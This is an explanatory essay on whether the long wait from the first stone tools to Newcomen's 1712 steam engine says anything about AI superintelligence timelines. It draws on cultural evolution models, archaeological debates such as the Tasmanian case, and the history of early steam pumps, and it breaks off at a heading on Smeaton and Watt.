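# From hunter-gatherers to the steam engine: what the history of technology says about the time to artificial superintelligence

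## The analogy and the dates behind it

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means an AI system that far outperforms the best humans at almost every cognitive task. Nobody has built one, and informed people disagree by decades about when anyone will. Most forecasts of the date, called AI timelines, are based on trends in computing and AI, but some people look much further back. They point out that early relatives of modern humans were chipping stone tools more than three million years before anyone had a practical steam engine, and argue that getting from today's AI to ASI might also take a long time. Others expect ASI soon based on the same history, because nearly all the progress from stone tools to the steam engine came near the end of that period.

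Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the nearer milestone, is an AI system about as capable as humans across most cognitive tasks. Authors define it so differently that a date for AGI means little without the definition behind it. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, gave an example in an interview with 80,000 Hours. A conference moderator asked her panel whether AI would probably be able to do everything humans can do by 2030, and seven or eight of about ten people raised their hands. Yet eight of the ten also thought that AI would create more jobs than it destroyed over the next ten years. When Cotra pressed some of them, they fell back on a much weaker definition of AGI, which existing products more or less meet. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* is far more demanding, and reserves the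 term for a system that works out how to work things out, then uses what it learns to reshape the physical world as thoroughly as humanity has.

### The dates

The oldest known stone tools come from Lomekwi 3, a site in West Turkana, Kenya. Harmand, Lewis and colleagues (2015), in *3.3-million-year-old stone tools from Lomekwi 3, West Turkana, Kenya*, dated them to 700,000 years before the Oldowan, previously the earliest known toolmaking tradition. The makers left pounding tools, chipped lumps of rock, and the platforms on which they struck them, according to Science News' *Earliest known stone tools unearthed in Kenya* (2015). Harmand told the magazine she expects even older tools to be found, perhaps from 4 million years ago or more, because the Lomekwi tools show too much skill for a first attempt.

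Calling these toolmakers "people" stretches the word. The genus *Homo* goes back only about 2.8 million years, and archaeologists have found no hominid fossils at Lomekwi 3 to show who worked there. Our own species, *Homo sapiens*, appeared about 300,000 years ago, and some of its members took up farming about 12,000 years ago. In 1712 Thomas Newcomen, an English ironmonger, built the first practical steam engine, a pump for draining mines. The length of the gap between early tool use and that engine depends on which starting date is used.

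| Start of the clock | Time before today | Wait until 1712 |
|---|---|---|
| First known stone tools | about 3.3 million years | about 3.3 million years |
| *Homo sapiens* | about 300,000 years | about 300,000 years |
| First farms | about 12,000 years | about 11,700 years |

Moving the start from the first tools to the first farms shortens the gap by a factor of about 280. Starting with the first tools makes sense if the subject is technology in general, and starting with *Homo sapiens* makes sense if one wants to hold the inventor's brain roughly constant. The first farms began the period when settled people could accumulate surpluses and equipment. But more than nine-tenths of the longest gap had passed before *Homo sapiens* arrived, so a count that starts at Lomekwi mostly covers a time when toolmakers had much smaller brains than ours.

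The end date of the gap is also a choice, though a less dramatic one. Newcomen's engine could not have moved itself along a road. Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* recounts that engineers needed high-pressure steam to make the engine small enough for a vehicle, and that steam engines never became light enough for most farm work. The powered tractor took off only with the internal combustion engine in the early twentieth century. Someone who wanted an engine that could do most kinds of heavy work might therefore choose an end date two hundred years later. That difference is negligible on a scale of millions of years, but it is longer than any of the AI forecasts below.

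### The argument in steps

Written out, the comparison goes something like this:

1. Early toolmakers could already shape materials to a purpose, yet the steam engine arrived only after the gap.
2. The gap was long mainly because the engine depended on ideas that nobody had yet had.
3. Today's AI is about as far from ASI, in ideas still missing, as stone tools were from the steam engine.
4. Researchers will find the missing ideas at something like the pace of the past.
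5. So ASI is a very long way off.

Only the first step is a matter of record. The second is an explanation of the record, and it could be wrong, because the toolmakers may have lacked metal, fuel, customers or enough people more than they lacked ideas. The third step needs a way to measure conceptual distance, and the fourth needs a reason to think that a few scattered bands of foragers and a modern research laboratory produce ideas at comparable speeds. Taken literally, the steps imply a wait of thousands or millions of years, depending on the row of the table, and no forecaster discussed here defends a wait that long. People do defend a looser version, which keeps the claim that ideas are missing but gets the number of years from another source.

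### A long wait

In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi makes the argument from missing ideas without the steam engine analogy. Tsvi holds that a very strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, which evolution collected through an enormous search, trying variations over a very long time and keeping those that grew into capable minds. Tsvi thinks human researchers have few such ideas and finds the ones they have unimpressive. The performance of current systems doesn't settle the matter, in Tsvi's view, because they do poorly on truly novel tasks and need far more data than a person to learn the same thing. Tsvi concludes that AGI is not extremely likely within ten years, which is a more modest claim than the conclusion of the argument in steps.

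Demski grants much of this and still expects a short wait. He points out that researchers who fail to build a better AI can try again, so they can deal with each shortcoming as they meet it, without a complete theory of intelligence. They may not even have to deal with every shortcoming, because an AI that was good enough at AI research could take over part of the search while still lacking other human abilities. He also admits that his median time to superintelligence is decades when he has lately been talking with Tsvi, and single-digit years when he has been talking with Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster known for short timelines. This should worry anyone who reasons from conceptual distance, because the estimate varies too much with his recent conversations to count as a measurement yet.

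One could try to make it a measurement by counting capabilities. On Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, both formerly of the research institute Epoch AI, compare the core capabilities AI still lacks with those it gained over the past ten to fifteen years, and estimate about three decades. Others can at least check this estimate, though it depends on who lists the capabilities and on whether the remaining ones are as hard as the earlier ones.

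The essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) disputes the inference that AGI is far off because an idea is missing. It grants, for the sake of argument, that AGI needs a breakthrough as big as the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. It then applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the further wait tends to match the time already elapsed. In a common form of the rule, if *T* years have passed since the last comparable breakthrough, the chance of waiting more than another *t* years is *T*/(*T* + *t*). The median further wait is then *T*, with a 25% chance that it is at most a third of *T*. Nine years after the transformer, the median is nine more years, with a 25% chance of three or less. For a breakthrough as big as modern deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the median is sixteen more years, with a 25% chance of about five or less.

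So AGI could be close even if it still needs a missing idea. But the rule's answer, like the table of dates, depends largely on where we start counting, in this case from the last event we judge comparable. The same essay lists the multi-layer perceptron, an early layered neural network, under 1967. If AGI needs something on that scale, the same formula gives a median of 59 years and a one-in-four chance within about twenty.

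### A short wait

The economist Robin Hanson draws the opposite lesson from the long record. *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (Hanson, 1998) divides two million years of economic history into hunting, farming and industry, with each mode growing about a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson concluded that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new and far faster mode within a century. In a later post, *Flexible Law Wins*, he made the stronger claim that the next transition is already overdue, based on how many times the economy doubled in size during each earlier mode. On this reading, the gap is long only because its early part was so slow, and anyone who averages over all of it will badly overestimate the wait for the next transition.

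A popular version of the analogy leaves out the economics. HackerNoon's *Human Amnesia Is Blinding Us to AI's Speed* retells the writer Tim Urban's thought experiment of bringing a person from 1750 to the present, where the shock might kill them. To шock somebody else as badly, the person from 1750 would have to fetch them from some 12,000 years earlier, before farming. The first jump took 12,000 years and the second about 275, so by this reasoning the next should be shorter still. The example is vivid, but it is hard to estimate how much change would kill someone from shock.

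Both versions extrapolate from very few cases. Holtz objected that the idea that history moves in such phases rests on just two transitions, and asked why anyone should expect a third to follow the same simple formula. Erdil replied that one can't assume the present growth rate will last forever either. Both points seem right, so the short-wait reading is a reason to take a speed-up seriously but a poor way to predict when one will happen.

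Such dates have a poor record. According to Fisher and Severini (2025) in *Making AI Inevitable*, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal output in the 1900s and expected technological progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Forecasters who expect this sort of growth to level off in an S-shape have also been wrong. One of them, Theodore Modis, estimated in 2005 that internet use would settle at around 72%, but in the United States it has since passed 90%.

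### Ten thousand years in twenty-five

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that she sees a pretty good chance that the world of 2050 will differ from today's as much as today's differs from the hunter-gatherer era, which she described as "10,000 years of progress rather than 25 years of progress". AI that automates all intellectual activity would cause this change. She expects that in the early 2030s AI systems will beat the best human experts at any task a person can do remotely from a computer. Within perhaps another year or two, these systems could be directing robots and factories that make more chips and robots, so human labour would no longer limit how fast things change.

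Cotra's claim of ten thousand years of change in 25 years implies an average speed-up of 400 times, or more than 500 times if the acceleration starts only around 2032. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* for a much smaller speed-up of ten times, or a century of technological progress in a decade. The size of the speed-up also depends on the starting point, which Cotra puts near the first farms. Counting from the first stone tools, it would be about 130,000 times.

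Cotra takes a date for very capable AI from elsewhere and uses the distant past to gauge what follows, whereas Tsvi and Hanson are arguing about how long people must wait for something new. If she is right, the length of the gap reflects how slowly unaided humans moved, and it is no longer a guide once AI does the work. Because her claim already assumes capable AI, it isn't evidence that ASI will come early.

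### Where forecasts stand

Recent individual forecasts span about thirty years, but they are for different events. Tsvi reports that Demski gives about a 50% chance by 2029 of a general intelligence that improves itself rapidly and without limit. Cotra's forecast of the early 2030s is for AI better than every human expert at remote computer work. In *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan*, his summary of the interview, Wiblin (2026) adds that she thinks superintelligence could follow the automation of AI research by a year or less. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives median dates for economic growth above 5% a year in the United States of 2035 to 2040 for Matthew Barnett and 2055 to 2060 for Erdil. Barnett and Erdil are forecasting the same threshold, so their twenty-year gap is a real disagreement. But growth above 5% is not ASI, so part of the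 gap between their dates and Demski's may only reflect the different events they are forecasting.

### What the comparison needs in order to work

Fisher and Severini argue that disputes over AI's future are fundamentally disputes over how to read the history of technology, and that such questions may never be fully answerable. That seems too pessimistic here, because parts of the comparison can be checked. A past wait is evidence about a future one only if whatever made the first wait long also affects the second, and to a similar degree. When Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, debated how fast AI might advance, Hanson titled one chapter "Abstraction, Not Analogy" and Yudkowsky titled his reply "Whence Your Abstractions?" As the two titles suggest, the comparison needs a general feature that the old and new cases share and a reason for choosing that feature over others.

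We first need to know what filled the gap. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky suggests that farming led to regular trade, trade to records of debt, and those records to writing, while surpluses and cities allowed some people to spend their whole lives on a single subject. He suspects that one specialist contributes more to a subject than a hundred farmers who think about it occasionally. If the toolmakers were held up because they lacked things like these, then much of the gap was spent waiting for prerequisites, meaning the materials, tools, knowledge or demand that must exist before an invention can work or make money. AI researchers already have writing, specialists and a large market, so the toolmakers' wait would be weak evidence about how long theirs will be. If the toolmakers were held up because certain ideas are hard to find however many people are looking, the comparison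 still has some force.

The other question is whether progress comes from discrete insights or steady accumulation. A discrete insight is a single new idea that a technology needs in order to work or to advance much further. Steady accumulation is progress through many small improvements, none of them decisive alone. If progress is steady, a forecaster can measure the pace so far and extend it, but if it depends on insights, a smooth trend may stop where the missing idea is needed, or a jump may come with little warning. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* describes the choice as between "aha" moments and a long slow grind, and adds that people who reach AGI by grinding might look back for the key insights and find none.

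People who think superintelligence depends on a missing insight don't always expect a longer wait than people who think it will come from accumulation. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, agrees with Tsvi that something essential is missing, because he expects superintelligence to come from a new kind of AI. He guesses that once this new kind of AI exists in some unimpressive form, the remaining research will take between zero and thirty person-years. By his reading, *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid progress along current lines, puts the same stretch at millions of person-years.

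## Why early technology changed so slowly

Most of the time between the first stone tools and the steam engine passed while toolmakers' brains were still evolving. Early toolmakers might have been unable to think of a better tool or to learn from others how to make one. That explanation doesn't work for the last 300,000 years or so, because brain size has changed little while technology has gone from stone points to steam engines and well beyond.

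So brain growth can't explain why technology sped up within our own species. Intelligence could still have mattered, because even a constant level of it can limit progress. People with much better memories and quicker reasoning might have reached the steam engine far sooner. Brain size is also a crude measure, since the wiring can change while the size stays the same. But if people's minds were roughly the same in the slow and fast periods, something else must have changed.

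### What a slightly better brain could do

The usual explanation is cumulative culture: knowledge and skill that people pass on and improve over generations until no individual could reinvent it alone. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) gives the example of the bone-tipped arrows that foragers made in Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America. Making one took fourteen steps, four types of wood, six other materials and seven tools, four of which were used only for making arrows. A small mistake in straightening the wood or fixing the feathers could spoil the result. One person probably couldn't have worked all this out in a lifetime, but each maker started from what earlier makers knew.

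Someone who thinks brains were the limit can accept this and reply that cumulative culture required a better brain. Other apes learn from each other, but they make nothing like the arrow. Perhaps a small change in memory, or in the ability to imitate, let our ancestors copy each other well enough for improvements to accumulate. In that case, a small change in brains had an enormous effect on technology, but only after a very long delay.

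Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about this in their debate. Yudkowsky stressed how little evolution had to change in an ape's brain to produce a species that could reach the Moon, and thought modest improvements to an AI might have similarly large effects. Hanson gave more credit to culture. He thought humans pulled ahead because they could reliably pass on innovations, and that growth then came from many people sharing many innovations, with no single mind far ahead of the rest.

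Some of the evidence favours Hanson's emphasis. Neanderthals had brains of similar size to ours, and Henrich speculates that their technology differed because they lived in smaller or less sociable groups. He also cites a study of orangutans and chimpanzees by van Schaik and colleagues, in which the chance to associate with others beyond close kin predicted how many learned behaviours a group had, while food scarcity and free time did not. Still, even the most sociable orangutans don't make arrows, so the brain must set some limit.

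It may be impossible to separate the two causes for the early part of the gap. *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2016) describes a simulation of genes and culture that starts with a small population whose members learn little from each other. A feedback loop develops in which richer culture favours genes for learning from others, and better learners sustain a richer culture. If something like this happened to our ancestors, culture helped shape the brains that later made more culture possible.

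### How a population can lose a skill

Henrich's 2004 paper presents a mathematical model of how useful skills build up and disappear. The model follows one skill, such as making nets, in a population of *N* learners. In each generation, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person.

The typical learner who copies an expert falls short of the expert by an amount α (alpha), which is large for skills that are hard to pick up by watching. Learners also differ from each other, by an amount that depends on β (beta), because they guess, misremember and experiment in different ways. Occasionally one of these differences makes a learner better than the expert, and the next generation has a better expert to copy.

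To work out which effect wins, Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The best of *N* people then beats the average person by β ln *N*, where ln is the natural logarithm. Those who copy the best person end up, on average, α − 0.577β below that person's level. (The 0.577 is Euler's constant, and it appears because the long tail pulls the average above the most typical value.) Subtracting the loss from the lead gives the change in average skill per generation:

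Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

If the result is positive the skill improves, and if it is negative the skill ebbs away. Setting it to zero gives the number of learners needed just to stand still:

*N*\* = e^(α/β − 0.577)

Suppose β is 1, and α is 5 for an easy skill and 8 for a hard one. Then suppose the pool of learners shrinks from 4,000 to 800.

| Skill | Change per generation with 4,000 learners | Change per generation with 800 learners | Learners needed to stand still |
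|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (α = 5) | +3.87 | +2.26 | about 83 |
| Hard (α = 8) | +0.87 | −0.74 | about 1,670 |

The easy skill keeps improving, but more slowly, while the hard one declines, even though nobody has become less intelligent. The decline ends once people fall back on something simple enough for 800 learners to maintain.

An occasional genius doesn't save the hard skill either. Henrich points out that people could reinvent it repeatedly without archaeologists finding a trace, because each time there would be too few learners to keep it going. This matters for the claim that the gap was long because people lacked ideas, since somebody in a population below the threshold may have had the idea many times.

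The formula also implies that a small change in brains could have a large effect. Suppose people become slightly better at imitating, so that α for the hard skill falls from 8 to 7. The number of learners needed drops from about 1,670 to about 620, and a population of 800 goes from losing the skill to improving it. Yudkowsky had this kind of change in mind. But with α fixed, populations with identical brains can gain or lose the same skill depending only on how many people are learning it, which fits Hanson's view just as well. Choosing between the two views would require values of α and β for real tools, which Henrich hoped archaeologists would estimate by experiment.

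Henrich's model is mainly about whether a population can keep the technology it has. Above the threshold, doubling the number of learners adds only 0.69β to the change per generation, however large the population already is. In the economist Michael Kremer's model of long-run growth, by contrast, more people means proportionally more ideas.

### Whom people copy

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, first object that learners in real societies do not all find and copy the single best practitioner. In simulations where learners copy the majority, or only their own parents, skill no longer depends on the number of learners. If learners copy at random, skill depends on their number only within a certain range of population sizes. They add that, according to many ethnographers, children in small-scale societies learn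 mostly from their parents.

Henrich had already addressed learning from parents in 2004. If learners copy the best person only a fraction *p* of the time, and their parents otherwise, the right-hand side of his formula is multiplied by *p*. With *p* at one tenth, skills grow or decay at a tenth of the speed, but the number of learners needed to maintain them doesn't change. The effect disappears only when *p* is zero, the case his critics simulated. Henrich and colleagues also cite evidence that people learn in two stages, first from their parents and then from anyone who is visibly better. Among the Aka, foragers in central Africa, some learn from great hunters and prestigious shamans. On majority copying, Henrich and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which people relied more on copying success when one option had a clearly higher payoff.

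This seems a good answer to the objection about parents, but another objection remains. The model treats skill as something people get by copying and then keep at a fixed level, whereas Vaesen and colleagues point out that people can practise more. They imagine a community that catches 100 fish a day with nets, loses some members to disease, and now catches only 90. In Henrich's account, these people switch to a simpler method, like fishing with a hand line, but they might keep using the nets, since they have fewer people to feed. *N* could fall quite far before anyone gave up a useful tool. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) also objects that the model works as claimed only if one assumes implausibly high levels of skill.

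### Tasmania

Henrich built his model to explain why the Tasmanians had so few tools. People walked to Tasmania from the Australian mainland about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas covered the land bridge between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. For about the next ten thousand years, the Tasmanians had no contact with anyone else. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanian toolkit had only about 24 items. The peoples of the mainland, 200 kilometres to the north, had nearly all of these plus hundreds of specialised tools, including nets, boomerangs and spear-throwers.

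The Tasmanians' ancestors had at least one skill that later Tasmanians lost, which was making bone tools. Bone tools on the island go back at least 18,000 years. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool from 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every one from 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago, the bone tools had disappeared. Meanwhile, stone tools got a little better, as people made smaller, finer ones from stone they fetched from further away. Henrich's model predicts this mixture, because a smaller pool of learners can still improve an easy skill while losing a hard one.

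Henrich calculates the size of that pool from an estimated 4,000 Tasmanians at the time of European contact. He assumes that men and women learned different skills and excludes children, which leaves about 1,000 learners. Excluding older people, who seldom take up new practices, leaves 800. Before the sea rose, the pool had also included people in southern Australia.

Henrich argues that climate doesn't explain why the Tasmanians lacked these tools. Tierra del Fuego is colder and ten degrees further south, and people there hunted seals and birds as the Tasmanians did, but with bows, nets, snares and four kinds of barbed spear. They also wore sewn capes and paddled bark canoes. There were at least twice as many of them as there were Tasmanians, and they kept in contact with larger groups to the north. The Tiwi, about 5,500 people on two islands off Australia's northern coast, had little contact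 with the mainland. In a comparison of 23 foraging peoples, they and the Tasmanians tied for the simplest tools for getting food.

Vaesen and colleagues think the story of Tasmanian decline is mostly wrong. They write that bone points are the only kind of artefact the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the broken end on something rough. Long after the last bone point, Tasmanians were still making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, all of which are harder to make. If a group with fewer learners loses its hardest skills first, the Tasmanians should have stopped making baskets before bone points. Henrich disagrees about the boats, which he describes as crude canoe-rafts that women swam alongside and pulled.

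Henrich wrote that the Tasmanians had "lost, or never developed" the missing technologies, and he thought both possibilities equally puzzling. But only technologies they once had can support the theory that isolation makes people forget. Even the best-known loss, that of fishing some 3,800 years ago, is in doubt, because the archaeologist Everett Bassett has argued that the older fish bones came from the stomachs of seals. In their reply, Henrich and colleagues left the Tasmanian evidence for a separate paper and said that little depends on a single case.

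A clearer example of forgetting may be the Torres Islands in the Pacific, where the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers found in the early twentieth century that people had only flimsy bamboo catamarans. Their ancestors must have come in something better. But Henrich concedes that Rivers' evidence is too thin to favour any one explanation, so Tasmania is still the main case, and it is more an illustration of the model than confirmation of it.

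### Counting tools

A better test is to compare many societies at once, as Kline and Boyd (2010) did in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*. They studied fishing gear from ten groups of Pacific islands around the time of early European contact, counting each society's tools and the number of working parts in each tool. In the science writer Matt Ridley's examples, a stick for prying clams off a reef has one part, while a bamboo crab trap with a baited lever has sixteen. Islands with more people had more kinds of tools and more complicated ones. Islands suit the question because the sea makes it easier to tell who was in contact with whom, and Kline and Boyd took contact into account. Earlier studies of peoples on continents had found no effect of population, but they did not measure contact.

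Ten societies is still a small sample, and the anthropologist Dwight Read argued in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* (2012) that neither the Oceanic nor the Tasmanian data support Henrich's model. A larger study's results were closer to Kline and Boyd's. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), Collard and colleagues studied 40 small-scale societies that grew or herded their food. Population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools and 39% of the variation in the total number of parts. When they added measures of the risk of food shortage, population was still the only factor with a statistically significant effect.

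The results for hunter-gatherers look quite different. *Tool use as adaptation* describes another study by Collard and colleagues, of peoples in North America between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries. It supports the risk hypothesis, since people made more specialised and elaborate tools where a failed hunt could mean starvation than where food was easier to get. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size against at least one rival explanation. Only two, both of food producers, favoured population, while four found that toolkits varied with risk alone. They add that even the two that favoured population didn't account for specialisation of labour. Larger societies have more full-time smiths and carpenters, who get better through practice, so larger populations could have more complex tools even if Henrich's mechanism had no effect.

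The evidence that population affects technological change comes mainly from farming societies, which appeared only at the end of the slow period. Before then everyone was a hunter-gatherer, so it is harder to use population to explain why early technology changed so slowly.

Henrich and colleagues reply that the negative studies measured the wrong population. The *N* in the formula is the number of people who share knowledge, and hunter-gatherer bands exchange members, visitors and ideas with their neighbours, so a census of one band or language group may be far too low. They cite a study of stone points in prehistoric Texas that found no effect of local population. The bow and arrow reached Texas after spreading across North America over thousands of years, and without that contact the people there would not have had it, however useful it might have been. Australians never invented the bow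 in 50,000 years, though it is hard to believe that nobody on the continent ever had a use for one.

The reply is reasonable, but if unmeasured contacts can explain any negative result, then studies of connected peoples can hardly count against the theory, and most hunter-gatherers were connected. Vaesen and colleagues were not persuaded, and subtitled their rejoinder, *Reply to Henrich et al* (2016), "The Tasmanian effect and other red herrings". *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size* (2023) still described the evidence as conflicting, and mentioned the suggestion that population may matter more among food producers than among hunter-gatherers.

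### Looking further back

The Acheulean, a tradition of stone hand-axes, changed very little over more than a million years. Hopkinson and colleagues have suggested that this was because populations were small. But its makers also had smaller brains than ours for much of that time, so we can't tell from the Acheulean whether population size or brain size was the limit.

The later appearance of more complex tools and symbolic objects is more informative because it happened within our own species. In 2009, Powell, Shennan and Thomas tried to explain why this change came at different times in different parts of the world. They used genetic data to estimate when each region reached the population density Europe had when the change occurred there. In several regions, the estimated date matched the date of the change. Vaesen and colleagues dispute this explanation, citing newer genetic estimates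 in which Africa's population was shrinking when the change came there, between 90,000 and 75,000 years ago, and Europe's was at a historic low when the change came there.

Both sets of estimates may be too unreliable to settle this. As Henrich and colleagues explain, geneticists infer past population sizes from the diversity of living people's DNA, and that diversity depends on how much groups mixed as well as on how many people there were. Groups that keep apart preserve more genetic diversity, which raises the genetic estimate of their population. But they also share fewer skills, so Henrich's model predicts less technology, as it would for a smaller population.

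Models differ on how much this mixing matters. In *Greater than the sum of its parts* (2017), people can invent tools outright or combine existing ones, and larger populations lose fewer tools. The number of tools a population ends up with grows with the square of its size for simple inventions, and with the fourth power for combinations. Doubling a population would give it four times as many simple tools and sixteen times as many combined ones, far more than two separate groups of the original size could hold between them. If this is roughly right, a few scattered bands would have had much less technology relative to their numbers than the first towns. But the logarithmic relationship in Henrich's model implies a much weaker effect, and the archaeological record is too patchy to show which is closer to the truth.

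### Groups in the laboratory

Experimenters can control the size of a group. Maxime Derex and colleagues had 366 male students play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The students first watched demonstrations of how to make an arrowhead and a fishing net. The net earned more but was harder to make. After each attempt, players could see the others' scores and watch one of them work step by step before trying again.

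*Derex et al. reply* (2014) reports that, at the end of the experiment, nobody was still making nets in eight of the pairs, five of the groups of four, two of the groups of eight and one of the groups of sixteen. There were at least eleven groups of each size, so the larger groups kept making nets much more reliably. A second experiment from 2013, by Muthukrishna and colleagues, had a similar result, according to Nature's news report on the two.

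*Group size and cultural complexity* (Andersson and Read, 2014) reanalysed the data and concluded that larger groups had done worse, arguing that more groups lacked nets than one would expect if people played as well in large groups as in small ones. Derex and colleagues replied with a different baseline. They estimated that a player alone would settle for arrowheads 80% of the time. If players acted independently, both members of a pair would do so 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), but all sixteen members of a large group would do so less than 3% of the time. The results fit these odds well. Individual players in larger groups were somewhat more likely to make nets, but the difference was not statistically significant.

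The answer supports the finding but makes it more modest. A larger group kept the net mainly because it had more chances that at least one member could make it. That is enough for Henrich's mechanism, which needs only one good expert for others to copy. But the effect follows almost from arithmetic alone, and it doesn't show that living among more people made anyone a better learner.

Another experiment suggests that a larger population can even make learning harder. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) asked successive generations of participants to make paper planes after seeing those of one, two or four people before them. The planes flew further over the generations only when each participant had a single person to learn from. With two or four, participants had better planes available to copy but didn't benefit,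 perhaps because there was too much to keep in mind. A child who can spend years beside the best maker in the village may not have this problem. Even so, a larger population can't help much unless learners can work out whom to copy and have time to copy them.

### Time spent forgetting

If Henrich is even partly right, people spent much of the time before farming losing knowledge and relearning it. Nobody knows how much, because a skill that a few people invented and their grandchildren forgot usually leaves no archaeological trace. If the risk hypothesis is closer to the truth, people kept their tools simple for long periods because they didn't need better ones. Either way, the length of the gap is a poor measure of how hard the ideas were to come up with.

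Writing changes both sides of Henrich's formula. A written account can outlive the only person who knew how to do something, so less is lost in copying, and it can reach people who never met the author, so there are more learners. Many skills are hard to put into words, though, so a craft can still die out with its last practitioners. Digital records preserve even more, because a copy of a program does exactly what the original did. α and β are then both zero, and the formula gives no change. Copying causes no losses but also no lucky accidents, so any improvement has to come from someone trying to make one.

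Researchers looking for the missing pieces of ASI can build on almost everything their field has published, and if a laboratory closes, its papers and much of its code remain. How long they take will depend on how hard the remaining problems are and how much work goes into them. They won't lose thousands of years to solving the same problem again and again after the people who knew the answer died.

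## What the steam engine had to wait for

In the first century AD, Heron of Alexandria, an engineer in Roman Egypt, described the aeolipile, a hollow ball that spins as steam escapes from it. The first practical steam engine came more than sixteen centuries later, in 1712. Heron's description survived in writing, so the idea had not been forgotten. But his readers lacked several other things they needed to build a practical engine, including some that had nothing to do with steam.

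### Heron's spinning ball

Keyser translates Heron's instructions in *A New Look at Heron's "Steam Engine"*. A covered cauldron of water sits over a fire, and a bent tube carries steam through the lid into a sphere that can turn. The steam escapes through nozzles that point in opposite directions, turning the sphere.

In *Hero's steam engine*, Lewis describes getting a modern model to spin at 5,400 revolutions per minute, apparently a record, but it produced little useful power. Geared down to drive a small crane, it raised 200 to 300 grams by half a metre in about 15 to 18 seconds. That is about 0.1 watts, from a burner that put nearly 800 watts of heat into the boiler.

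A larger ball would be stronger, but it would still waste nearly all its fuel. The steam leaves very fast and carries away most of its energy, and the ball could capture much of that energy only if its nozzles moved at a similar speed. Draining a mine takes a slow, heavy pull, which the ball provides poorly. The historian Bret Devereaux (2022), in *Why No Roman Industrial Revolution?*, adds that someone has to keep refilling the ball with water and heating each new load from cold, and he concludes that it had no practical use.

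### The weight of the air

Useful engines became possible once people understood that air has weight and presses on everything. In the 1640s the Italian physicist Evangelista Torricelli showed that the atmosphere can hold up a column of mercury about 76 centimetres high. In the 1650s Otto von Guericke, a German who had invented an air pump, pumped the air out of a pair of joined metal hemispheres, and teams of horses failed to pull them apart. Neither man was trying to drain mines, but their work implied that anyone who could cheaply empty a cylinder again and again could use the pressure of the atmosphere, nearly 15 pounds on every square inch, to do work.

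*The Making of Steam Power Technology* (Nuvolari, 2004) begins its history of the engine with Denis Papin, who had assisted the physicists Christiaan Huygens and Robert Boyle. In 1690 Papin published a design for an upright tube with a piston inside and a little water at the bottom. Heating the tube turned the water to steam, which raised the piston until a catch held it. As the tube cooled, the steam turned back into water and left a vacuum. When Papin released the catch, the air outside drove the piston down hard enough to raise a weight over a pulley. The device gave only one stroke per heating, so it couldn't pump a mine, but it showed that condensing steam could create a vacuum and that air pressure could then drive a piston.

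Thomas Savery, an English inventor, developed a pump without a piston for mines between 1695 and 1702. Steam filled an iron vessel and condensed when cold water was poured over the outside, leaving a vacuum. The atmosphere then pushed mine water up a pipe into the vessel, and fresh steam forced it further up. Air can push water up only about 34 feet, even into a perfect vacuum, and Savery's pump raised it 20 to 30. The steam could push it about as far again, but no further, because the boilers of the time couldn't safely hold high pressure. The pump found little use in mines, though people used it to supply fountains and large buildings.

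### How Newcomen's engine worked

Newcomen gave the engine a separate boiler and made the air push a piston. The cycle ran like this:

1. The piston hung from one end of a rocking beam and the pump rods from the other. The rods were heavier, so they sank and pulled the piston up, and steam from the boiler filled the cylinder beneath it.
2. A valve shut off the steam and a jet of cold water sprayed into the cylinder. The steam shrank to a tiny fraction of its volume as it turned to water, which left a partial vacuum.
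3. The air above the piston pushed it down. This pulled the other end of the beam up, and with it the rods and the water in the pump.
4. Fresh steam entered and drove out the used water, and the rods began to sink again.

The Hopkin Thomas Project's *The Newcomen Engine* describes the engine of 1712 as having a cylinder 21 inches across, so the atmosphere could press on the piston with about 5,000 pounds of force. Newcomen expected to lose a quarter to a third of that to friction and an imperfect vacuum. The engine made 12 strokes a minute and raised 10 gallons per stroke from a depth of 153 feet, which is about five and a half horsepower. Builders could get more force by widening the cylinder, and they needed only longer rods for a deeper mine.

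The engine also worked with imperfect parts. No workshop could bore a cylinder accurately enough to fit the piston tightly, so Newcomen sealed the gap with a leather disc and a layer of water. The boiler didn't have to be strong, because the steam was at roughly atmospheric pressure.

The main fault of the early engines was that they wasted coal. Every stroke heated the cylinder with steam and then cooled it with water, so much of the coal went to reheating the metal. Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018) reports that they burned 45 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. Coal mines could still use them because they had plenty of fragments too small to sell. Operators then cut consumption to 30 pounds through many small improvements.

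### Smeaton and Watt

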